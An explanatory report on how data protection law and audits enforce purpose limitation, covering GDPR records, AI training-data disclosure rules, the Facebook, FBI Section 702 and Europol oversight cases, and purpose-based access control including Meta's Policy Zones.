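Critics such as the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle replied that rules on use are hard to enforce and that the law must limit collection too. Bedoya and Vladeck (2014), privacy specialists at Georgetown University's law school, made a detailed case in comments to the US Department of Commerce, arguing that mass collection is not inevitable. For example, a facial recognition system can't identify people until somebody creates a database of their faces, and regulators in Ireland and Hamburg had made Facebook delete the faceprints of its EU users. A shop that wants to track customers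 by their phones' Wi-Fi signals has to buy equipment to do it.

They also used one of PCAST's own premises to criticise its position. If new algorithms will reveal things that nobody can foresee, then nobody can list all the harmful uses in advance. PCAST's proposal that rules specify outcomes rather than technologies partly answers this. A ban on medical profiling, for instance, would cover methods that do not exist yet. But the proposal does not help when a society recognises an outcome as harmful only later.

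Bedoya and Vladeck give the example of the American census. In 1942 Congress repealed the census's confidentiality protections, and the Census Bureau sent the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The government then interned many of them, and the bureau's role became publicly known only in 2000. An audit of whether the bureau had followed the rules would not have protected anyone, because Congress had changed the rules and the bureau already held the data.

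A law that concentrates on use also depends heavily on its enforcer, which in the United States is often the FTC. In *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy Law and Policy (2016)*, a review of Hoofnagle's book, Tushnet (2016) writes that Hoofnagle considers the agency's work the country's most important regulation of information privacy, and that most of this work takes the form of settlements. A settlement usually comes after the conduct and binds only the company that signs it.

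Software can monitor for misuse more continuously, but it also has difficulty determining purpose. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an algorithm that automatically checks logs against conditions such as timing, but leaves clauses about purpose for someone to check another way. *SGX Enforcement of Use-Based Privacy* (Birrell, Gjerdrum and colleagues, 2018) considers a system in which companies declare the type of each use and a monitor logs their declarations. A company could lie, but an auditor could later discover the lie from the log. This should deter a company that fears detection, but not one willing to break the rules regardless.

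Bedoya and Vladeck still regard rules on use as an "indispensable backstop". Their example is Target, an American retailer that worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. A shop can't sell prenatal vitamins without learning that somebody bought them, so limits on collection would not have helped much, but a ban on medical profiling could have. They think the law can limit both collection and use, and call the choice between them "something of a straw man".

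The idea of redundancy suggests how to combine checks on collection with checks on use. Collecting data that no permitted purpose requires is like referring a clear X-ray, and data minimisation already lets an inspector object to it from the form alone. These cases are the easiest to prove, but PCAST's advice to focus on use might encourage authorities to neglect them. However, an authority that checked only collection would have found nothing wrong at Target.

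## Written records of purpose and what they prove

Regulators can't watch every database, so the GDPR requires companies to write down what they do with personal data and why. The main documents are a notice for the people whose data is used, an internal register called the record of processing and, for risky projects, an impact assessment. Their weakness is that the company writes all of them itself.

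A chatbot company might store users' messages to generate replies and detect abuse. A year later, its research team might start copying the messages to train a new model without telling the users.

### Notices, registers and impact assessments

Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data directly from people to tell them at that point why it wants the data, what its legal basis is, who will receive the data and how long it will keep the data. Article 14 imposes a similar duty when the data come from somewhere else, but the company usually has up to a month to comply and is exempt if telling everyone would take disproportionate effort. Online, these notices are usually part of a public privacy policy.

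Under both articles, a company must tell people about a new purpose before using their data for that purpose. The chatbot company's policy was true when users signed up but became misleading when the research team copied the first message. Users who reread the policy would not notice this, because its wording had not changed.

Article 30 requires the record of processing, which is more detailed. A data protection authority can demand to see it, but Article 30 gives users no such right. An entry for the chatbot's messages might look like this:

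| Required information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | The chatbot company's name and address, and its data protection officer's contact details |
| Purposes | Generating replies; showing users their past conversations; detecting fraud and other abuse |
| People concerned | Account holders; people mentioned in messages |
| Types of data | Message text, uploaded files, account number, time, IP address |
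| Recipients | Cloud hosting firm |
| Transfers outside the EU | Backup copies in the United States, under standard contract terms |
| Time limit for deletion | 30 days after the message; one year if flagged as abuse |
| Security | Encryption; access only for the support and abuse teams |

Once the research team copies the messages for training, the line on purposes is false because it omits that use. To hide this, the company would have to falsify other lines too, because the training copy outlasts the 30-day limit and the research team has access that the entry rules out. If a contractor labels conversations for the team, the list of recipients is also wrong. An inspector can check these lines against the company's systems and invoices, so the lines on deletion and access may be better evidence of purpose than the line on purposes.

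Article 30 doesn't expressly require companies to keep old versions of the record. After a complaint, the chatbot company could add "training" to its listed purposes and hand over the record as if "training" had always been there. It would be harder for the company to change its privacy policy unnoticed, because users and web archives may have copies.

A record can also be wrong because the lawyer who wrote it didn't know what the engineers were doing. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed more than 180 people who work with data in the EU. They found important gaps between practice and regulatory expectations, and concluded that technical and legal staff need to work together more closely. The survey was about data quality, but a company whose technical and legal staff don't work closely together will probably keep poor records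 of purpose too.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before a company starts any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company must describe what it plans to do and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. It must take advice from its data protection officer if it has one, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment. The authority sees the assessment if it asks, or if the company has to consult it because a high risk remains despite the safeguards.

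The chatbot company might write a false assessment that covers only abuse detection and describes the training copy as an archive of evidence about abuse. This lie is harder to sustain than a false line in a register, because the company must explain why it needs each operation. If it claims it must keep every harmless message for three years to catch fraudsters, a reader can see that the explanation is implausible.

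### Who has to prove what

In *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte électronique judiciaire)* (C-60/22, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the controller bears the burden of proof under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which sets out the duty to demonstrate compliance, known as accountability.

Suppose an authority suspects that the chatbot company trains on users' messages. If the authority had the burden of proof, it would have to find the messages in the training data. Because the company has the burden, the authority can ask what went into the training set and expect file lists, code and deletion logs in reply. If the company never kept these records, that counts against it. The burden matters most when the surviving evidence fits both an allowed and a forbidden purpose, because the company then loses.

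Authorities can't apply the rule with complete strictness. Tschantz and colleagues thought it practically impossible to prove that someone acted only for an allowed purpose, so every controller would fail a strict test. Article 5(2) doesn't state how much evidence is enough. A company probably has to give a coherent account of its purposes that matches its systems, and an authority will ask for one only if it becomes suspicious.

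In the German case behind the ruling, a man applied for asylum in May 2019, and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees rejected his application based on an electronic file about him. He challenged the decision in a Wiesbaden court, which asked for the record of processing for the file. The office did not produce a complete record. It also failed to produce an agreement dividing responsibility for the electronic mailbox through which it had sent the file. The Wiesbaden court asked whether these failures made the processing unlawful. If they did, the man could have been entitled to have his data erased, and the court could have been forced to annul the decision.

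The CJEU has held that missing records do not make processing unlawful. Processing is lawful if it has a legal basis and meets related conditions, which do not include keeping a record. The GDPR also treats missing records as less serious than a breach of its principles. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €20 million or 4% for breaching the principles. A missing record does not in itself show that anyone's rights have been infringed. The supervisory authority can still order the controller to correct its records, and people can complain or claim compensation for any damage. German law does not allow fines against public authorities, but the Court considered these other remedies sufficient.

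If the court had ruled the other way, a clerical failure could have entitled every customer of a company to have their data erased, even if the company had used the data properly. But the ruling leaves a company that has misused data with a reason to keep poor records. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum fine is €100 million for having no record and €200 million for breaching purpose limitation, so it might prefer to have no record if an accurate one would prove the more serious breach.

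The burden of proof reduces this advantage, because a company without a record must demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Court said only that a missing record isn't enough to establish an infringement. An authority could still count the missing record as one of several gaps in a company's account of what it did.

### What AI training summaries would reveal

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The provider must use a form that the Commission issued in July 2025.

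According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and the websites that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10% of domain names. They disclose little about licensed data, and they need to name other private datasets from third parties only if these are publicly known. They give the amount of each kind of data as one of three very broad ranges and don't have to reveal the exact mix.

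In the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), the section on user data matters most for the chatbot company. A provider must give minimal information about data from people's interactions with its products, including its AI models. If the summary for one model reports no such data and the summary for the next one does, readers learn that the company has started training on what users type. Unlike Article 30, the template also has a field for the summary's version, with links to earlier ones, so readers can see when a provider has changed an answer.

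But the user data section shows only that a company trains on messages, not whether it told users that it would. To find that out, a reader has to compare the summary with the privacy policy that users saw when they typed their messages. The form does require a purpose for crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, but the provider declares that purpose too. The form covers only training, so the summary would stay the same if the chatbot company started using messages to target advertisements.

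Article 53 also requires providers to keep a technical file, which is not public but is available on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The file describes where the training data came from and how the provider obtained and selected them, which could help an investigator trace a dataset back to the chatbot's logs. It would not settle whether the use was allowed, since an entry such as "user conversations, 2024 to 2026" is accurate whether or not the users knew. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will go further by requiring providers' data governance to cover the purpose for which any personal data in the training set were originally collected.

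California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data online. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the current text in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. The text lists twelve items for the summary, including how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, whether they contain personal information, when the data were collected and when the developer first used the datasets. The law defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*).

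The dates are the best clue to a change of purpose. If the chatbot company started collecting messages in 2022 and first used them in development in 2026, it probably collected them for something else. If it planned to train on them all along, its 2022 privacy policy should mention training.

This clue helps only if a developer dates each dataset separately, and AB 2013 may not require that. ECJ Law, an American law firm, explains that the legislature replaced an earlier requirement for a "description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary of the datasets". The firm thinks a single collective summary arguably conflicts with the law's purpose, but expects some developers to claim this is enough. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, including information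 from users, and says that collection began around 2018. Readers cannot tell from that one date when OpenAI first trained on data from the users of any particular product.

### Compliance and litigation

The first evidence suggests that compliance with the European rule is poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the Commission issued the form.

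The duty had applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The search therefore shows only how many developers complied before fines were possible. Blankvoort and colleagues also cite earlier research on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only 44.2% of models there had a model card, a short description of the model and its uses, even though providing one was already customary.

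Blankvoort and colleagues created 242 measures of a summary's quality. They apply 46 of these to scraped data and only 14 to user data, probably because the form requires so little about users. A summary could therefore score well overall and still give chatbot users very little information.

A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission says the AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly but will not check whether particular content went into a model. Data protection authorities still decide whether the provider used personal data lawfully.

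In *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, Mazur finds nothing in the AI Act that directly ensures that data protection authorities and the AI Office tell each other when they open proceedings about general-purpose models. The AI Office might hold a technical file that lists user conversations as training data while a data protection authority holds a register that does not mention training, and each document would look fine by itself. Mazur suggests making such notification mandatory.

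AB 2013 itself sets no penalties, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and that California's Justice Department has requested money for the work.

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has challenged California's training data disclosure law in court, arguing that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is vague, and would take the company's trade secrets. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block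 California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the company's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undermine other disclosure laws.

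California's lawyers defend AB 2013 partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. This defense may help the law survive. But if the courts accept that broad descriptions are enough, developers will have less reason to give the separate dates that could expose a change of purpose.

### What a declared purpose is worth

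Critics can object that all these documents record only what a company declares. A dishonest company can write "detecting abuse" as easily as an honest one, and software that relies on the declaration has the same weakness. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works out whether a use of data is lawful before authorising it. Privacy experts must first tell the system which legal basis applies and whether people know the purpose. Their answers expire after a time and the experts must reconsider them, which should catch outdated answers but not deliberate lies.

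A written declaration commits a company to an account of its purposes that later evidence can contradict. Suppose a former employee reveals that a chatbot company trained on users' messages. If the company's register listed only generating replies, storing past conversations and detecting abuse, it can't plausibly claim that training was among its purposes from the start. Without a written statement, the regulator would first have to establish the original purpose, and the company could adjust its story to fit whatever had leaked.

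This reply is convincing only if the declaration is specific. If the company had written "improving our services", the employee's evidence would not clearly contradict it. Biega and Finck argued that replacing such a phrase with a precise one hardly restricts what a company does. They may be right about its conduct on the day it writes the notice, but precise wording makes a later breach much easier to prove.

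The declaration also has to remain unchanged until the evidence appears. Public notices and training summaries are hard to alter unnoticed, but they are usually vague. The register and the impact assessment are more detailed, but the company keeps them in its own files, where it could more easily change them unnoticed. An authority could reduce this problem with little effort by requesting the registers of large companies at intervals and keeping dated copies. It would then know what each company had claimed at the time, but would still have to inspect the company's systems to find out whether the claim was true.

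## Audits and inspections of how data are used

Somebody has to look at what happens inside a company to find out whether its register is true. Some ways of doing this would almost certainly miss a forbidden use that leaves no sign at collection. Suppose again that a shop collects phone numbers to send login codes and secretly uses them for advertising too.

The cheapest audits check that policies exist. The auditor reads a shop's rules on personal data, asks whether staff have had training, and confirms that somebody reviews new projects. This might expose a careless shop that has no rules, but a dishonest shop would pass because it can have the same rules as an honest one and ignore them.

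An audit of access logs checks who opened which records and when. If somebody in the advertising team searched phone numbers collected for security, the log should show it. But the log would look normal if a security engineer with permission to open the records exported them for a colleague, or if the security and advertising software shared an account. A log entry can also be consistent with both an allowed and a forbidden purpose, so some organisations require staff to record a reason for each search.

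The most thorough audits trace the data through the company's systems. The auditor follows a phone number, for example, from the form to every database, program and outside firm that receives it. A copy in the advertising system would reveal the shop's misuse, no matter who put it there. Tracing takes a lot of work in a company with thousands of databases, and the trail usually ends where the data leave the company. Tracing also misses misuse when one program uses the same copy for both a permitted and a forbidden purpose, unless the auditor examines what that program does.

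### Facebook and the auditor it chose

In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it told users they could keep information private, then let others see it. The settlement required an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC and paid for the work, although the FTC was supposed to approve the process. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, said of such arrangements that "we've been trying to do it on the cheap", according to the Daily Herald.

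A researcher's personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and about their friends, which Facebook's rules then allowed. The researcher passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *FOIA Cases*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, dates the improper collection to 2014–2016 and puts the number of users affected at 87 million. The quiz had sent Facebook's servers the same kind of request as any other app that asked for friends' data.

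PwC's assessment for 2015 to 2017 did not flag the transfers. In the redacted copy that EPIC (2018) obtained, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". PwC signed the assessment on 12 April 2017. Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica by then, according to 9to5Mac's *PwC audit gave Facebook’s privacy protections a pass*.

Even a better audit might have missed the transfer when it happened. Facebook banned developers from passing data on, so a check of its policies would have found nothing wrong. A log would have shown the quiz taking friends' data, but many apps did that. Tracing the data would have had to continue onto the researcher's own computers. By 2017, however, Facebook knew about the transfer, so an assessment that required it to list every known breach of its rules by a developer should have brought the case to the FTC's attention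 a year before the newspapers did.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, criticised these assessments within weeks of the scandal. Gray, a former FTC employee, pointed out that the agency was receiving attestations, in which the auditor gives an opinion on managers' claims about the company's controls. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an audit measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, whereas an assessment certifies that the company meets a standard it set for itself. A company can therefore pass an assessment without checking what developers do with data, if it never promised to check.

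Gizmodo Australia reports that Gray's most drastic recommendation was for the FTC to stop relying on attestations altogether. Failing that, Gray recommended that the FTC tell assessors in detail what to cover, including how consumer data flows through the company's systems and any violations of the order during the period. Assessments would then focus less on checking policies and more on tracing data.

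PwC reached the opposite conclusion in its next assessment. It could not finish the work but said it would have found the controls not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then the scandal was public and the FTC was investigating, so PwC was confirming a failure that others had exposed.

The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook, which came with a $5 billion penalty, addressed several of Gray's criticisms. The assessor must now gather its own evidence by sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can reject or remove the assessor. Facebook must also report incidents in which others improperly obtain or use the data of 500 or more users. It may not use phone numbers that people gave for account security for advertising.

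Facebook still pays the assessor, but the new arrangement seems to have produced more candid reports. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the new assessor had found in the privacy programme. The company, by then called Meta, contested the proposal.

### FBI searches in foreign intelligence data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets US agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and collection looks the same whether or not anyone later searches the collected messages for that American. Much of the legal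 protection for Americans therefore applies to the search.

The fullest public account is *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Under the FBI's rules, an employee who searches the data must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and choose terms that don't bring up much else. A 2024 law bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime.

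For years, auditors had few records they could use to check whether these conditions were met. In 2018 the court that supervises the programme found that the FBI's repeated improper searches made its procedures unconstitutional. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) made staff record why they had searched for an American, and the court criticised the FBI for not doing the same. The FBI began asking for a reason in 2019, but let staff pick one from a menu. The court doubted that this was much use, and in 2021 the FBI made staff write an explanation in their own words.

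Audits by Justice Department lawyers uncovered serious abuses by FBI staff, who had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress and, in one batch, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Staff also had to state when they were searching only for evidence of a crime, and such searches sometimes required the court's permission. When the department reported that staff had made no such searches about Americans in three months, the court said this "strains credulity".

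Searches using Americans' details have since fallen sharply. The figures below are estimates for the twelve months to November of each year. The last figure comes from an FBI letter reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

| Year | FBI searches using Americans' details |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
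| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

Most of the rise in searches in 2021 came from large batches run in one investigation of foreign hackers. The steepest fall followed a change to the FBI's software. Its databases used to include Section 702 data in every search unless the employee opted out, so many employees searched it by accident. From mid-2021 they had to opt in, and large batches needed a lawyer's approval. Audits helped by revealing the accidental searches, but the new default probably prevented far more of them than reprimands could have.

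Compliance improved as well. The FBI's internal audit office found that 82% of a sample of searches from 2020–21 met the legal standard, and 96% of a smaller sample from 2021–22. Both samples included data collected under other parts of the act. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labelled as concerning an American. In the first year, the department's lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. The government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the rate at 98.9%. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' rulings and did not review individual searches.

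The lawyers found that 68 of the 127 searches failed the legal standard itself. In 37 cases the employee had mistyped the search term, in 13 the search was too broad, and in 18 there were too few facts to justify it. None failed because the employee had the wrong purpose. Perhaps no employee did, but purpose is also the hardest condition to check. An auditor can compare a written explanation with the case file to see whether the facts support it, but an employee with a genuine case and a private reason for looking would pass.

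The audit also depends on searches being labelled correctly. In a separate review of 10,667 searches that the FBI had labelled as not concerning Americans, the lawyers found 64 that did. These looked like mistakes, but someone who wanted to hide a search could mislabel it and face only a spot check. In one such check, the lawyers drew a random sample of 498 searches from across the FBI. If 1 search in 1,000 were improper, the sample would have only a 39% chance of containing any, since 1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁸ ≈ 0.39.

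The most serious gap involved unlogged searches. The FBI's main database had a filter that let staff choose a person from a list of those in contact with a foreign target and read that person's messages. The FBI did not count this as a search, so the system did not record it or require a reason or a lawyer's approval. An audit of the logs therefore could not have revealed the filter. The Justice Department learned of it in August 2024. The department's lawyers have no access to the database, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it and have found other troublesome features that way.

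The lawyers thought that if the original search met the legal standard, most filtered searches based on it probably did too, because each only narrowed the original. They had no records to check this. Any filtered searches for Americans probably still broke the rules, because staff had not obtained a lawyer's approval or written down a reason. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, published by Just Security, argues that the true totals and the compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. It was written by campaigners for stricter rules, but the inspector general's account supports them on this point. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with logging. The Brennan Center, another critic of the programme, cites press reports that a classified court opinion of March 2026 describes a similar filter still in use at the FBI, and others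 at the NSA and CIA.

Heavy auditing may also deter proper searches. Several officials told the inspector general that they feared staff were missing threats because of the paperwork, "audit fatigue" and the risk of discipline, which some employees called "FISA jail". None of the interviewees who ran searches admitted to avoiding proper ones, and nobody has studied why the number of searches fell. Just Security proposes requiring a warrant, so that a judge examines the reason before the search instead of an auditor afterwards. The government used to object that this would overwhelm the courts, but that argument is weaker with 7,413 searches a year than with 200,000.

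Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorisations remain in force, under the court's supervision, until they expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. In November, supporters in both parties were trying to restore the law before the new Congress began, possibly through the annual defence bill, while opponents demanded a warrant requirement. The duty to audit every search was due to end by April 2026, but the FBI had told the inspector general that it would keep working with Justice Department lawyers to review them all.

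### Europol's unsorted files

Europol, the EU's police agency, receives large datasets from national police forces, such as the contents of seized phones and computers. EU law allowed it to process data only about certain groups of people, including suspects, victims, witnesses and suspects' contacts. A suspect's phone may also contain messages from a dentist or a child's school, and Europol can't tell whose data it has received until someone sorts them.

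The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that oversees EU bodies, opened an inquiry in 2019 after Europol's director raised the problem. The EDPS found that Europol was keeping large datasets without establishing whether the people in them belonged to any permitted group, and admonished the agency in September 2020. Europol made some changes but set no time limit for sorting the data. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered it to sort new datasets within six months of receiving them and delete any data still unsorted by then. The EDPS gave Europol a year to do the same with the data it already held.

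This breach was easier to establish than an improper FBI search because an inspector needed to know only how old a dataset was and whether Europol had sorted it, not why anyone wanted it. The same was true of the test database that Digi forgot to delete.

Europol objected that complex investigations often take longer than six months, and the EU's legislators largely agreed. Their amendments to Europol's governing regulation, which took effect in June 2022, give it up to 18 months to sort a dataset and let it extend that to three years. They also let national authorities retroactively approve Europol's continued use of data it already held. The EDPS said that this undermined its independence and asked the EU's General Court to annul the retroactive provisions. The court dismissed the case as inadmissible in September 2023.

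### Independence, records and consequences

| | Facebook under the 2012 order | FBI searches | Europol datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | PwC, chosen and paid by Facebook | Justice Department lawyers and an FBI office, paid from public funds | The EDPS, a public body independent of Europol |
| Main evidence | Managers' statements about their controls | Search terms and written reasons, but not filtered searches | The age of each dataset and whether Europol had sorted it |
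| Consequences | None from the clean 2017 report | Reports to the court, new software and rules, discipline | A deletion order, which legislators largely overrode |

Facebook picked and paid its own auditor, which may have contributed to the failure there by giving the accounting firm a reason not to look too hard. But the FBI's main auditors weren't fully independent either, since the FBI is part of the Justice Department, and they still found thousands of violations. They had a definite legal standard and a record of individual searches to test against it, while PwC was giving an opinion on controls that Facebook had described. When the FBI's records were missing, as with the filter, the same lawyers could only guess. The three cases differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most, but an independent auditor could not have done better without the log.

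The auditors also needed someone who would act on what they found. The Justice Department's lawyers had to report violations to a court that could refuse to approve the FBI's procedures, and the FBI made several of its reforms in response to that court. The EDPS could issue a binding order, formally a stronger power, but it could not stop legislators who preferred to change the rule.

In the report, the inspector general also warned about resources. The FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacant posts, and in 2025 the FBI moved the office into another division and eliminated the job of its head. Changes like these can weaken an audit office even when the rules about data stay the same.

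### How often authorities inspect

The FBI's auditors set out to check every recorded search for an American, which is far beyond what a data protection authority could attempt across a whole economy. France's authority, the CNIL, which is one of the more active in Europe, reported 384 inspections in 2021, 345 in 2022, 340 in 2023 and 321 in 2024. In 2024 it received 17,772 complaints, or about 55 for each inspection.

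France has several million businesses. Even if only 100,000 of them held enough personal data to be worth inspecting, the CNIL's 321 inspections a year would reach each one about once every 310 years on average. The CNIL picks its targets partly from complaints and partly from themes it chooses each year, so a large company with many unhappy customers can expect an inspection much sooner.

However, choosing whom to inspect based on complaints works badly when a change of purpose is hidden. People complain about what they notice, such as unwanted calls or a refusal to delete an account, and a customer may not notice that their phone number has gone to the advertising team. The CNIL's totals also include checks that it makes online or by requesting documents. These can show that a website sets unlawful cookies or that a register is incomplete, but they will rarely show that a phone number has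 moved from one internal database to another.

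## Enforcing purposes inside computer systems

An inspector usually arrives after a forbidden use has happened, if at all. A company could instead build the rule into its software, so that no program can copy phone numbers from the security database into the advertising system. To do that, the company has to know where its data go, and in 2021 some Facebook engineers warned that Facebook did not know this about its own data.

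### The ink in the lake

Privacy engineers on the team that ran Facebook's advertising products wrote in an internal document, which Vice obtained and reported on in 2022, that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". They could not confidently promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected such promises. They compared users' data to a bottle of ink that the company had poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle.

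A spokesperson replied that the document left out Facebook's "extensive processes and controls", and that treating the document as proof of non-compliance was "simply inaccurate". Facebook did have some controls, such as a flag that stayed attached to users' data if they opted out of having it used for advertising. But company representatives also told Vice that Facebook did not have technical control over every piece of data.

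The spokesperson had a point, since engineers who want money for new infrastructure have a reason to describe the old infrastructure harshly, and a company that can't rule out a misuse hasn't necessarily committed one. But the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, which is difficult if its own engineers can't trace the data.

Two senior engineers gave similar evidence in March 2022 to a court-appointed expert in the Cambridge Analytica litigation. According to The Intercept (2022), the expert asked what personal data about 55 of Facebook's internal systems held. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any single person could say and thought that even a team would need significant effort to find out. Zarashaw said that Facebook's engineers rarely drew diagrams of their systems, so the code was often its own design document. Meta replied that it was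 no surprise that one engineer didn't know where all the data were. That is fair, but it also means that a lawyer filling in the company's record of processing could not have found one person who knew.

### Access control by purpose

Ordinary access control limits who can open a file, and purpose-based access control also limits what they can open it for. *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (Wolf, Pallas and Tai, 2021) describes the usual design. A table, column or row has a list of allowed purposes and may also have a list of prohibited ones. A program requesting the data must declare its purpose, and the database releases the data only if the lists permit that purpose.

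The purposes form a tree, with broad ones at the top and narrower ones on the branches below. If A(p) is the set containing a purpose p and every broader purpose above it, the rule is:

access for p is allowed if A(p) ∩ Allowed ≠ ∅ and A(p) ∩ Prohibited = ∅

Suppose the shop allows the use of phone numbers for "running the account", which includes "login codes" and "promotions", but prohibits their use for "promotions". A request to use a number for "login codes" succeeds because the broader purpose is allowed. A request to use it for "birthday offers", a type of promotion, fails because of the prohibition, even though "birthday offers" also falls under "running the account".

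The database cannot check whether a program's declared purpose is true. An advertising program that declares "login codes" as its purpose will get the phone numbers unless the shop also limits which purposes each program may declare.

Copying causes a second problem. Suppose the security team runs a permitted job that copies the phone numbers into a new table, next to each customer's last login time. The restriction applies to the original column, so the advertising team can read the new table unless somebody remembers to restrict it too. Derived data are even easier to miss. A score for how quickly each customer answers texts may contain no phone numbers, and nobody looking at it would guess that it came from a security system.

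Meta ran into these difficulties with its access lists and with simple checks in its code. The lists worked only if the company stored data for different purposes separately, and engineers had to keep auditing the code as it changed. Meta also mapped how data moved between its systems, which helped find the copies, but only after the data had moved. It found that these methods did not scale once a rule applied across dozens of systems.

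### Restrictions that follow the data

Information flow control attaches the restriction to the data and everything made from them. Its basic rule is that an output must be at least as restricted as each of its sources. Suppose a company may use message times for catching spam and fixing faults, and payment records for catching spam and billing. If it combines the two, it may use the resulting table only for catching spam. Writing P(x) for the permitted purposes of a dataset x, any dataset z made from x and y must satisfy:

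P(z) ⊆ P(x) ∩ P(y)

Combining more data can therefore remove permitted purposes but never add any.

According to Information Age, Facebook assumed in 2021 that it could attach lasting policies to data in this way. The engineers who wrote the leaked document doubted that this would satisfy regulators and wanted a single choke point for all the data entering the advertising systems. Meta nevertheless built a system of labels, called Policy Zones, after several attempts. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists three early ideas that turned out to have gaps: passing policies automatically from service to service, using one policy for every privacy requirement, and running the checks for every data store at a single choke point.

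Meta explains the current design with an example from its messaging apps. An engineer sets up a logger, a piece of code that records events, to collect message metadata, such as when a message was delivered, but not the message's text. The engineer labels the logger MESSAGING_DATA. A central configuration lists the purposes for which staff may use data with this label, and Meta limits who can create, attach or remove the label.

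The logger sends its records to a queue, which must carry the same label. The records then go into a table named message_metadata in Meta's data warehouse, which supplies data to the company's analysts and many of its AI training jobs.

Another engineer then writes a daily job in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, to count how many messages each user has sent. The job reads message_metadata and writes the counts to a new table, messages_sent. When the job runs, a parser intercepts the query and breaks it down into its inputs, outputs and the transformations between them. The software can then connect messages_sent to message_metadata, even though the new table has a different name and contains only totals.

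A program called the Policy Evaluation Service uses this information to check the flow. It gathers the restrictions on all the source tables and tests whether each allows the job's purpose. It can also test whether the destination has the same labels as the sources and whether the job checked for users' consent where the rules require it.

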